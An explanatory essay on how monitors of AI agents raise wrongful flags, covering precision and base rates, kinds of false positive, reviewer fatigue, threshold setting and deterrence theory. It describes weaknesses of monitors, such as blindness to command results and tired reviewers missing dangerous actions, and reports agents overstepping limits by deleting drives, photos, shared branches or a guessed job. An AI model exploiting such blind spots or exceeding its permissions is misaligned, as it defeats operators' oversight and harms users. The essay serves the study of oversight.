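# What happens to oversight when monitors wrongly flag a well-behaved agent

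## Monitors, flags and the ways a flag can be wrong

An AI agent is a program, usually a language model with access to tools, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for its work. Operators can rarely watch every step, so they use monitors. A monitor can be a person, a fixed rule or a second model. It checks the agent's behaviour and can raise a flag, which is a signal that an action may be a violation. If the agent has done nothing wrong, the flag is wrongful, also called a false positive.

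A single wrongful flag may waste only a minute, but many of them can change how people respond to later flags, what the agent does to avoid being flagged, and how strictly the operator monitors. Much of the evidence for these effects comes from older settings, especially hospital wards and computer security centres, where people have dealt with false alarms for decades.

### One action, step by step

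Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project. The agent finds a folder of temporary files and deletes it with `rm -rf`, a command that removes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The programmer loses nothing, because the project's tools recreate the files on every run.

The suspicion is still reasonable, because chores like this one have gone badly wrong. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, a user reported that an agent in Google's Antigravity programming tool deleted an entire drive while trying to clear a project's cache. In *Incident 1441*, an agent assigned to organise a desktop allegedly deleted about 15 years of family photos.

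*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a guard, a monitor that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. The operator sets a threshold. Actions that score below it run, and the rest are flagged and go to a person. Whether an action is flagged therefore depends on the threshold as well as on what the agent does. If deleting the temporary folder scores 60, it is flagged at a threshold of 50 but not at 70.

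Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 to letting through an action that someone should have blocked, and a penalty of 1 to sending either a harmless or a dangerous action to a reviewer. Leave aside Turan's middle category of actions that merely need approval, and let *p* be the probability that an action is dangerous. Letting the action run carries an average penalty of 50*p* and sending it to a reviewer carries a penalty of 1, so review is better once *p* exceeds 1/50, or 2 percent. For actions right at that threshold, 98 flags in 100 fall on harmless actions, even though the threshold is set correctly. Turan chose the ratio of 50 to 1 rather than measuring it, but other fields use the same reasoning. CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of a missed event are so serious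 that forecasters may be justified in warning too often.

The flag can then block the action, stop the session or go to a human reviewer, who decides what to do about it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that mostly blocks actions. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer route, and a person steps in after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews actions while the agent keeps working, and can stop the conversation or alert the operator. By then the folder may already be gone. OpenAI tells developers that a flag means the actions need review and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. A wrongful flag in Anthropic's system usually means the agent has to make one more attempt, while in OpenAI's it can end the whole task, because OpenAI offers no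 general way to resume a stopped conversation.

### Counting right and wrong flags

An action is either a violation or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not, which gives four outcomes. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them violations, and the monitor's record comes out like this:

| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 9 (correct flags) | 27 (wrongful flags) | 36 |
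| No flag | 1 (missed violation) | 963 (correctly left alone) | 964 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are violations, before anyone looks at a flag: 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that draw a flag: 27 in 990, a little under 3 percent. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real violation: 9 in 36, or 25 percent. (Doctors call it positive predictive value.)

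So a monitor that leaves more than 97 percent of harmless actions alone can still be wrong in three out of four of its flags. The first figure is a share of all harmless actions, and the second is a share of all flags. Harmless actions outnumber violations 99 to 1, so the small percentage wrongly flagged can outnumber the violations caught. If the same monitor watched a worse-behaved agent, with 100 violations in 1,000 actions, it would flag about 90 violations and 25 harmless actions, and its precision would rise to 78 percent. A vendor's false-positive rate, measured on one set of actions, may roughly hold on another, but precision has to be recalculated for each agent and each job.

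Even experts find it hard to work out how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes a study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely cancer was after a positive screening test. The physicians were given the base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Their answers ranged from 1 to 99 percent, and the right answer was about 5 percent. When another 24 physicians received the same information as counts of patients, 16 gave the right answer.

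Two of the terms are also easy to confuse. Weather forecasters distinguish the false alarm rate, the share of uneventful occasions on which they gave a warning, from the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event followed. In the table above, the rate is under 3 percent and the ratio is 75 percent. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier article by the same authors that had reversed the standard layout of the two-by-two table. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 people working in security operations centres, which watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The figure in the title comes from one analyst's remark about the share of alarms that turn out to be nothing. It is a false alarm ratio, equivalent to a precision of about 1 percent, and does not mean that 99 percent of harmless events set off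 an alarm.

### Four kinds of wrongful flag

The 27 wrongful flags in the table may have little in common. How to fix a wrongful flag depends on what caused it, and there are four kinds of cause.

The simplest kind of wrong flag is the misread event, where the monitor mistakes what happened for something else. Fixing it takes a better monitor. One analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues had a customer who sold a type of furniture called a "drop table", presumably one that folds down. Attackers use the same words as a database command to destroy data, so every sale set off an attack alarm. The centre could not switch the alarm off because it was also there to catch real attacks. A monitor of the tidying agent would make a similar mistake if it lost the end of a long folder name and scored the command as a deletion of the whole project. The equivalent in intensive care is the technically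 false alarm, which *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* describes as one whose cause does not correspond to reality.

A benign trigger is an event that matches the rule exactly but is harmless. If the rule is "flag any command that deletes a folder with all its contents", the tidying agent did exactly that, and the monitor worked as intended. Security analysts see this constantly, for instance when an alarm correctly reports an outdated version of Java that the company has decided to keep. Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* call such a case a "benign true positive" and give the example of a penetration test, an attack that an organisation orders against its own systems. Microsoft separates these cases from plain false positives because analysts generally do not want to see a false positive again, whereas an alert on expected activity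 may catch a real threat next time. Microsoft notes that activity caused by maintenance work would be a true incident outside the maintenance period, and its exceptions for such cases expire after 24 hours by default. Avoiding these flags requires giving the monitor more information about the circumstances or adding a narrow exception, since a more accurate reading of the command would not help.

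Some alarms are accurate but need no response. Hospital researchers call these nonactionable, a term that also covers false alarms. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives the example of a brief dip in a patient's blood oxygen that the monitor measures correctly but that needs no intervention. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, the international standard for medical alarms counts an alarm as actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. For the coding agent, the counterpart would be a correct flag that the next run will find its temporary files missing, when the project's tools will recreate them anyway. "Wrongful" fits this kind least well, because a bedside alarm isn't an accusation. The similarity to the agent's case is in the experience of the person who responds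 and finds nothing to do.

When a rule is disputed, reviewers disagree about whether the same action was a violation. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Anthropic counts this as a violation because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another reviewer could say the agent did what it was told.

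Such disagreement is common even among people who have written definitions in front of them. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people judged the safety of each of 84 agent actions and were unanimous on 70. *AURA-Eval* also dropped eight cases, half of them because more than one label was defensible. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people labelled 160 complete agent runs as safe or unsafe and agreed on 128, or 80 percent. The model used as a judge agreed with any one person 78 percent of the time, about as often as the people agreed with each other. One reviewer's view that a flag was wrong is therefore fairly weak evidence that it was. Turan had a language model play three reviewers of different temperament, and the pragmatic one passed 87 of 125 actions as safe while the cautious one passed 45. Because the reviewers were simulated and Turan had picked hard cases, the gap is better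 evidence of how much judgments can change with tolerance for risk than of how often real reviewers differ.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of disagreement to three sources. A reviewer may have misunderstood the task, which calls for training and quality control. The policy's wording may be ambiguous, which calls for clarification. Or people may hold different values, which no rewording will settle without taking a side. The rule itself is in dispute only in the last two cases. The usual practice of going with the majority hides which source caused the disagreement. The table above hides it too, because it treats the correct column for each action as already known.

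### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer cluster. The agent looks up the user's jobs, finds only one, abc123, and cancels it. Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands. Anthropic withholds the results so that instructions planted in a file or a web page cannot influence the monitor. The monitor therefore cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. If the monitor blocks the cancellation, the flag is wrongful, even though it was reasonable given the information the monitor had. This is a benign trigger because the agent acted on a job the user had not named, but had a good reason that the monitor could not see.

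Anthropic's own log includes a similar case in which the agent was at fault. It picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command could have been identical to the one in this case. If the agent had happened to guess the right job, the user would have been content, but the agent would still have exceeded its permission, so the flag would have been correct. Whether a flag is wrongful depends on what the agent did and what authority and grounds it had, not on the outcome or what the monitor knew.

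It can also be unclear whether a flag on a failed attempt is wrong. Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder outside its project but does no harm because it lacks permission. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from the security centre of a supercomputing institute in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They tied 0.01 percent of the alerts to successful attacks and at least 27 percent to failed ones. If only a successful break-in counts as a violation, precision is about one in ten thousand. If attempts also count, it is better than one in four. For an agent, it seems right to count attempts because the question is how the agent behaved, but anyone comparing precision across two studies has to check what each of them counted.

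Blocking an action also removes evidence of whether the flag was correct. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the problem with bank loans. When a loan officer approves a loan, the bank learns whether the borrower repays. When the officer refuses, the bank never learns whether the borrower would have repaid. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. An operator whose monitor blocks the deletion of a folder is in a similar position. The operator may notice the harm from an action the monitor allowed, but won't see that a blocked action would have been harmless. D'Amour adds that the visible errors fall mainly on the lender and the invisible ones on the applicant. The analogy is imperfect because a reviewer can often tell from the record alone whether a folder was temporary, while no file shows what a refused borrower would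 have done. But the operator can't get a false-positive rate from a log of blocked actions until someone has reviewed them.

### Where the effects can appear

Wrongful flags can affect the reviewers and operators, the agent, or the monitoring regime, meaning the thresholds, exceptions, permissions and staffing around the monitor.

The best-known worry about reviewers is alarm fatigue, in which they respond to alarms more slowly, more weakly or not at all. People attribute this to exposure to many alarms that needed no response. Experiments can vary the share of false alarms and measure whether responses change, but they usually use short tasks with little at stake. Hospital records come from settings with real stakes but seldom isolate the cause. The log entry is the same whether a nurse was too worn out to respond or had correctly learned that the alarm almost never matters. *Alarm fatigue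 in healthcare*, a review of the field, also found that many publications don't formally define alarm fatigue.

Tests with AI agents can have a similar ambiguity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test that replaced one approval prompt, a request that a person allow an action before it runs, with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. These figures alone can't separate the effect of more needless prompts from the effect of a longer session, because the two increase together.

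Researchers can use theory to work out what an agent would have reason to do if its harmless actions keep getting flagged. One example is over-avoidance, which means giving up harmless, useful actions because they tend to attract flags. Experiments are needed to show whether any person or model actually behaves this way. A flag that leads to a refusal can change what a model does next within a session, whereas a flag that counts as a penalty in training can change the model itself. Studies of wrongly punished people offer ideas about both effects, but much of what drives people in those studies, such as resentment or fear for a job, has no established counterpart in a model.

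Changes in the oversight regime are the best documented but the least well explained. Anthropic published its figures on testers when it made an automatic check the default for many users, replacing constant approval prompts. Such an announcement gives the date of the change and the company's reasons, but it cannot show what would have happened under the old arrangement. Appeal records, where they exist, are also incomplete, because they contain only the flags that somebody thought worth contesting.

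## Why most flags can be wrong, and what a sensible reviewer then does

A monitor's precision depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, the false-positive rate *f*, and the detection rate *d*, which is the share of violations that the monitor flags. Out of all actions, the monitor correctly flags a share *bd* and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*)*f*, so

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

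This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Dividing the correct flags by the wrongful ones makes it easier to see what drives the result:

correct flags / wrongful flags = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (*d* / *f*)

The odds that a flagged action is a violation depend on two factors. The first is the odds of a violation before anyone sees a flag. The second is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a violation than a harmless action.

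Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions and 100 of them are violations, an assumed base rate of 1 in 10,000. The monitor catches 83 percent of the violations and flags 0.4 percent of the harmless actions, rates Anthropic has reported for its coding-agent monitor. That makes 83 correct flags and about 4,000 wrong ones, so about 2 percent of flags are correct. Each flag is strong evidence, since it raises the chance of a violation from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 49, but it is still probably wrong because violations are so rare.

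Here is the precision of the same monitor, still catching 83 percent of violations, at other base rates and false-positive rates:

| Base rate | 0.4% of harmless actions flagged | 0.04% flagged | 0.004% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 17.2% | 67.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.2% | 67.5% | 95.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 67.7% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

When violations are rare, cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth raises precision almost exactly as much as having ten times as many violations, because only the ratio of the violation rate to the false-positive rate matters. But reviewers would have about 480 flags to check with the better monitor, and about 4,800 with the worse-behaved agents. In practice the false-positive rate is the one to work on, since an operator can lower it and nobody wants more violations.

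Better detection helps much less. A monitor that caught every violation would add 17 correct flags to the 4,000 wrongful ones, and 2.4 percent of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could flag only about 1 harmless action in 12,000.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Stefan Axelsson (2000) made this case about software that watches computers for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of system activity) a day. If there were two intrusions a day and each left traces in 10 records, 20 of the million records would contain traces of an intrusion.

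A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 then has a precision of 66 percent. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions, precision is still 58 percent. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, which sounds low, precision falls to about 2 percent even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that people should judge the false alarm rate against the number of intrusions they expect, not against the number of harmless events.

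If every ten records count as one event, the worse detector produces about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. One security officer might manage to check 102 alarms a day, but Axelsson believed the officer would quickly learn to ignore them all because so few were real. This is the weakest step in the argument, as Axelsson acknowledged, because no one had run experiments on it in intrusion detection. Axelsson relied instead on studies of people running power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which seemed to indicate that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Later experiments on people who answer alarms tested this more directly.

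Axelsson also compared the requirement with published test results. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, while some that look for the signatures of known attacks came close to meeting the requirement. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was a guess, and the calculation covers only one kind of intrusion, but the same arithmetic applies to other base rates and other kinds of intrusion.

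### Why test results look better than daily use

Researchers who test monitors usually fill the test with violations, because otherwise they would have too few to count. This makes precision much higher in the test than it will be in use. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a detector for runs in which an agent quietly fails to finish its task. In one set of runs, 87 percent had failed, and the detector's precision was about 98 percent. They calculated that its precision would drop to 25 percent if 5 percent of runs failed, and to 6 percent if 1 percent did. The same arithmetic applies to monitors that look for violations.

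*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps that it will go on to do something unethical. To approximate real use, the paper recalculates precision as if 8 percent of cases were unethical. It had no figure for how often agents misbehave, so it used the share of chatbot requests that are malicious. Google's Gemma3-27B, which did well when half the cases were unethical, dropped to 35 percent precision. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since replaced by newer models, reached 100 percent but missed 31 percent of the unethical cases.

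Even a perfect score of this kind doesn't show that most flags will be correct when violations are rare. If a monitor raises no wrongful flag on 1,000 harmless cases, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). At that rate, if one action in 10,000 is a violation, only 2 or 3 percent of flags would be correct. An operator who needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 12,000 has to test the monitor on tens of thousands of harmless actions to find out whether it achieves that rate.

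Benchmarks are more reliable for comparing monitors than for predicting how often their flags will be right. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models that check reference lists for bad citations, notes that the tool with the higher ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate has the higher precision, whatever the base rate. The ranking therefore stays the same in real use, but the precision can change. With 2 percent of citations bad, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4 percent, or about 24 false alarms in every 25 flags. Even the monitor that ranks highest on such a benchmark can raise too many false alarms for its flags to be worth reading.

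### When ignoring a flag is the right response

Suppose a flag has probability *p* of being right. Let *L* be the average loss that an investigation would prevent if it is right, and *c* the cost of investigating, counting both the reviewer's time and the delay to the agent. By the same comparison that set the guard's threshold in the earlier example, the reviewer should investigate only if

*pL* > *c*

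If the reviewer knows nothing that distinguishes a flag from the average one, *p* is the monitor's precision. Suppose an investigation takes five minutes and costs $5. At the example's 2 percent precision, investigating a flag is worthwhile only if a violation would do more than about $250 of damage. Going through all 4,083 flags would take 340 hours, or about four hours for each violation found. That much work is justified if the typical violation is a deleted customer database, but absurd if it is a deleted cache that the software rebuilds by itself.

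Even an alert, careful reviewer can therefore be right to ignore flags from a poor monitor. But low precision alone never justifies ignoring them, because the reviewer also needs to know how much harm a missed violation would do.

Herley (2009) argued similarly, in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, that computer users who ignore security advice are entirely rational in economic terms, though experts often called them lazy, because the effort of following the advice would far outweigh their losses from attacks. The abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009), also says that all certificate error warnings, which browsers show when they cannot confirm a website's identity, appear to be false positives. If *p* really is zero, the warning is not worth reading, however large the possible loss.

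*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) suggests that something similar may happen in courts. Some American judges receive a "high-risk" flag when a scoring tool rates a defendant as likely to commit violence before trial. Such violence is rare, so the flags have low precision. Earlier research found that introducing one of these tools barely changed how many people judges detained, and the paper proposes that judges may sense how uninformative the flags are. That would fit the rule, but judges who distrust any tool would produce the same result, and the paper doesn't test which explanation is right.

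Herley's users made the effort themselves and also bore some of the losses. In a company, the reviewer spends the time but the company usually bears the loss, so the two may disagree about which flags are worth reading. Reviewers with a daily quota may skip flags that their employer would want them to read, while reviewers who expect to be blamed for any missed violation may insist on reading flags that aren't worth the time. Both are behaving sensibly given their own incentives, but the company gets too little review in the first case and too much in the second.

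Reviewers also usually have options between reading every flag and reading none. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the problem that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and it analyses policies that specify a waiting time. Further evidence can help a great deal. If a second monitor with the same error rates also flagged an action, and its errors were independent of the first one's, precision in the example would rise from 2 percent to about 81 percent. Real monitors tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, and a second flag from the same monitor on a similar action may add almost no information.

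Reviewers can also choose which flags to read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which sending only selected cases to people caught about 15 percent more misbehaviour than having them oversee everything, at the same 1 percent false-positive rate. It attributes the difference to people giving each case less scrutiny when they have to look at every one. The result is evidence that reviewing everything can catch less, but it comes from one comparison at one setting, so the usual difference could be larger or smaller.

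### Telling good judgement from fatigue

An operator who wants to tell a shrewd reviewer from a tired one has to look at what makes the share of flags each reviewer reads go up or down.

The cleanest way to tell whether a reviewer skips flags because most are wrong or because the reviewer is tired is to change the precision of the flags and the number of flags separately. If the flags become more precise but there are still 200 a day, a reviewer who skipped them because most were wrong should start reading more once the improvement becomes apparent. A tired reviewer should change little, because the workload is the same. If the number of flags falls and precision stays the same, the tired reviewer should recover, while the other has no reason to read a larger share unless time was also short.

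Ordinary records can also help show whether a reviewer is skipping flags because of fatigue or because reading them isn't worth the time. A reviewer who is weighing costs will skip flags on temporary folders and keep reading those on production databases, whereas a tired reviewer should read important flags less carefully too. Fatigue should also build up over a shift and lift after a break. Attention can also decline at first as a reviewer learns from experience that a monitor is poor, but a night's sleep won't reverse that decline.

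*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists several things an operator could measure in people who oversee agents. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Reviewers may disagree with the agent less and less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Operators can also plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

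None of these is conclusive alone, since reviews also get shorter with practice and disagreement also falls when the agent improves. Missing a planted error isn't conclusive either, because a reviewer who sensibly skips low-value flags will miss any error planted among them. A more useful test is to plant errors early and late in the shift, in cases everyone agrees are worth reading, and compare how many the reviewer catches each time. The drop in requests for information as stakes rise is probably the most informative item on the list, since the cost-benefit rule predicts the opposite. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that these measurements amount to workplace surveillance, and that people may start adjusting their work to suit them.

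### Choosing the threshold when mistakes have unequal costs

The operator controls how many flags reach the reviewer by setting the monitor's threshold. In the earlier example of the tidying agent, the penalty was 50 for each missed violation and 1 for each flag reviewed. Without a monitor, the 100 violations in 1,000,000 actions give a total penalty of 5,000. With the monitor, the 17 missed violations add 850 and the 4,083 flags add 4,083, for a total of 4,933, which is only slightly lower. If there were only 50 violations, the operator would do better to switch the monitor off. If the penalty for a missed violation were 500 instead of 50, the monitor would cut the total from 50,000 to about 12,600.

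Before switching anything off, the operator can raise the threshold for flagging. Flags with high scores should be right more often than flags with low ones, so if the average flag is only just worth reviewing, the lowest-scoring ones aren't. The operator should raise the threshold until the lowest-scoring flag that remains is just worth reviewing. Engineers plot the options as an ROC curve, which shows the detection rate and the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. As the threshold falls, each additional correct flag normally brings more false ones with it than the last.

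At one threshold, the detector that Naagarajan and Streif tested flags 10 percent of good runs and catches 63.2 percent of failures. At a stricter threshold, it flags 5 percent and catches 57.6 percent. In 10,000 runs with 100 failures, the looser threshold catches five or six more failures but wrongly flags 495 more good runs, which the detection rates alone don't show. The looser threshold is better only if missing a failure is at least about 90 times as bad as reviewing a flag.

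Naagarajan and Streif advise setting the threshold according to how many alerts the team can handle. This is easier because nobody has to estimate how much harm a missed failure would do. But it treats the team's size as fixed, when hiring another reviewer may be better.

The harm done by false flags also depends on what a flag triggers. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector for agents that are about to leak information. With the threshold set so that it flags 5 percent of harmless calls (a call is a single use of a tool), 24 percent of its flags were real leaks. The 5 percent figure is a fair guide to the wasted work if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but it greatly understates the disruption if each flag stops the agent, because 59 percent of episodes contained at least one flag. That share would have been about 69 percent if flags were independent,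 but they tended to cluster in the same episodes. For stopping agents, the researchers set a stricter threshold that would halt at most 5 percent of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak. At that threshold, the detector caught only 26 percent of leaking episodes by their first leak.

### Reviewers who tire as the flags pile up

The calculations so far assume that people review the last flag of the day as well as the first. Turan drops that assumption. In this model a reviewer can handle a certain number of reviews, the capacity *C*, without making any mistakes. After that, reliability falls with the number of reviews done so far, *ℓ*:

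*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran this simulated reviewer on 125 coding-agent actions with risk scores from a guard. A dangerous action can get through because it scores below the guard's threshold and is never reviewed, or because the reviewer is too tired to notice it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. With a capacity of 25, the best result came from sending 64 percent of actions to the reviewer, and 42 percent of dangerous actions still got through. When the guard sent everything, 57 percent got through. With a capacity of 10, 56 percent got through at best and 69 percent when the guard sent everything.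 With a capacity of 50, those figures were 22 and 39 percent.

So more review made the simulated system less safe. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. If the reviewer's reliability stayed constant, sending them one more action could waste time but could never let more dangerous actions through.

The steepness of the curve also matters a lot, and nobody has measured it. When the guard sends everything, dropping one early action from the queue moves every later one forward a place. With a capacity of 25, that makes the reviewer 2 percentage points more reliable on each of the 40 reviews during which reliability is falling. About two thirds of Turan's actions are dangerous, so the reviewer catches roughly half a dangerous action more on average. On the curve assumed here, letting an early action through unreviewed can therefore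 reduce the number of dangerous actions missed, even if that action has an almost even chance of being dangerous.

The test set is also unusual because Turan counts 83 of its 125 actions as dangerous, including 52 that only need approval. Even if the guard flags every action, about two thirds of its flags are right. The simulated reviewer gets tired mostly from real cases, whereas in the example of 1,000,000 actions almost all the work comes from wrong flags.

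The labels are also open to dispute. Turan assigned them alone. Agreement among the three language-model reviewers was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. The majority of the three matched Turan's label on 74 percent of actions. How well human reviewers would agree is unknown.

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026). They trained a system to divide image-classification tasks between a model and a human expert whose performance improves during a short warm-up and then declines. These experts were also simulated. Sharing the work beat leaving it all to the expert or all to the model when the experts tired, but not when they didn't tire. This supports the view that the benefit of holding work back depends on fatigue.

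Zhang and colleagues made one comparison with real people, using a 1997 study of specialists reading mammograms. The specialists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings without a break. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated experts the same decline, and their system still did better than its rivals. They didn't test the system with real readers, but the comparison gives some idea of scale. The mammogram readers lost 12 points in 100 readings, while Turan's reviewer loses 80 points in 40. With the slower decline, by the same rough calculation, an early action is worth approving without review only if its chance of being dangerous is below about one in twelve. The best policy would then be much closer to reviewing everything.

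Turan's other main source, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), leaves out fatigue. It assigns fraud alerts to a model and nine simulated analysts, each with a fixed limit on cases and the same accuracy from first to last. Taking the limits and the unequal costs of errors into account lowered the cost of mistakes by 8.4 percent on average. For an operator, planning around a fixed limit may be safer, since the number of cases a team can review in a day is easier to establish than how its accuracy declines with fatigue. In such a system, wrongful flags do harm by taking up review capacity needed for real violations.

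Turan's reviewer tires at the same rate whether the flags are right or wrong. An operator can reduce that fatigue by hiring more reviewers or sending them fewer actions. Axelsson's security officer stops responding because the alarms are so often false, even when there is time to check them all. Hiring more reviewers or sending them fewer actions would not solve this problem unless the flags also became more accurate.

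## How wrongful penalties change what an agent has reason to do

If an agent is penalized when flagged, wrongful flags change its incentives as well as the reviewer's workload. Economists worked out much of the theory while studying courts that sometimes convict innocent people. Their models assume that the agent compares the likely gains and losses of each choice. That describes a driver or a contractor better than a language model, so this section begins with people.

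Suppose a violation would bring a person a benefit *b*, and the penalty is *s*. From here on, *q* is the chance of a penalty after a violation, and *p* is the chance of a penalty after compliance. Violating is worth *b* − *qs* on average and complying is worth −*ps*, so the person has reason to comply only if

*b* < (*q* − *p*)*s*

*Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) gives an example with a fine of $50 and a court that convicts half of all offenders. If the court never fines an innocent person, offending costs $25 on average, which deters anyone who would gain less than that. If it also fines one innocent person in ten, staying innocent costs $5 on average, so offending costs only $20 more. People who stand to gain between $20 and $25 now have reason to offend.

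Garoupa and Rizzolli credit this argument to a 1986 article by the economist Ivan Png. Raising the rate of wrongful convictions by one percentage point weakens deterrence as much as raising the rate of wrongful acquittals by one point, because each narrows the gap between *q* and *p* by the same amount. Schwartz's encyclopedia entry *Legal Error* (1998) groups Png's model with the one in Polinsky and Shavell's *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (1989) because both treat compliance as a yes-or-no choice.

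The two errors have equal weight only if the guilty and the innocent receive the same penalty. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, found that American defendants who were later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicts. Sarel's explanation is that judges who are unsure of guilt may convict but reduce the sentence. If the wrongly convicted paid $25 instead of $50 in the example, offending would cost $22.50 more than innocence, up from $20. An operator could do something similar by requiring one more attempt after a doubtful flag and discarding the whole session after a well-supported one. Other economists predict that wrongful convictions do more damage than wrongful acquittals because people dislike risk and losses, and laboratory experiments have tested this.

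Precision and the base rate don't appear in the condition. In the earlier example, only 2 percent of the monitor's flags were right, but it flagged 83 percent of violations and 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If every flag carried the penalty, a violation would still raise the agent's expected penalty by 0.826*s*, compared with 0.83*s* if the monitor never made a wrongful flag. Wrongful penalties therefore barely weaken the incentive to comply. The greater danger is that reviewers, seeing how few flags are right, stop acting on them. If they act on one flag in ten, chosen at random, that increase falls to about 0.083*s*.

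### Mistakes about the act and mistakes about the person

In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, Lando (2004 working paper; journal article 2006) objected that Png's argument doesn't apply to every kind of mistake. A speed camera can misread a car's speed, which is a mistake about the act, or its number plate, which is a mistake about identity. Driving slowly doesn't protect anyone from receiving another driver's fine. If everybody has a 10 percent chance of paying someone else's $50 fine, obeying the limit costs $5 on average, while speeding costs $25 plus the same $5. The difference is still $25, so mistakes about identity don't weaken deterrence.

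Garoupa and Rizzolli replied that when a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender goes free. In their version of the example, mistaken identity raises the offender's chance of escaping conviction from 50 to 60 percent, and the difference again falls to $20.

The disagreement is over whether the court would otherwise have caught the offender. In Garoupa and Rizzolli's example, each wrongful conviction replaces a correct one. But many crimes would go unsolved anyway, so convicting the wrong person protects the culprit only if it ends a search that would have succeeded. Lando had allowed for this, supposing that one offence in ten leads to a wrongful conviction and that the search would otherwise have succeeded in 30 percent of those cases. The offender's chance of conviction then falls by 3 percentage points instead of 10, and the difference in the example is $23.50. Lando chose both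 percentages for illustration, and considered a wrongful conviction rate of one in ten very high for most serious crimes.

*The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* (2015), a working paper that Lando and Mungan (2018) later published in a journal, extends the objection to mistakes about the act. (A type-1 error is a wrongful conviction.) People who obey the law generally come before courts less often, so they have fewer chances to be wrongly convicted. If the authorities investigate only after someone has suffered harm, and lawful behaviour prevents the harm, a law-abiding person faces no risk of wrongful conviction for that act.

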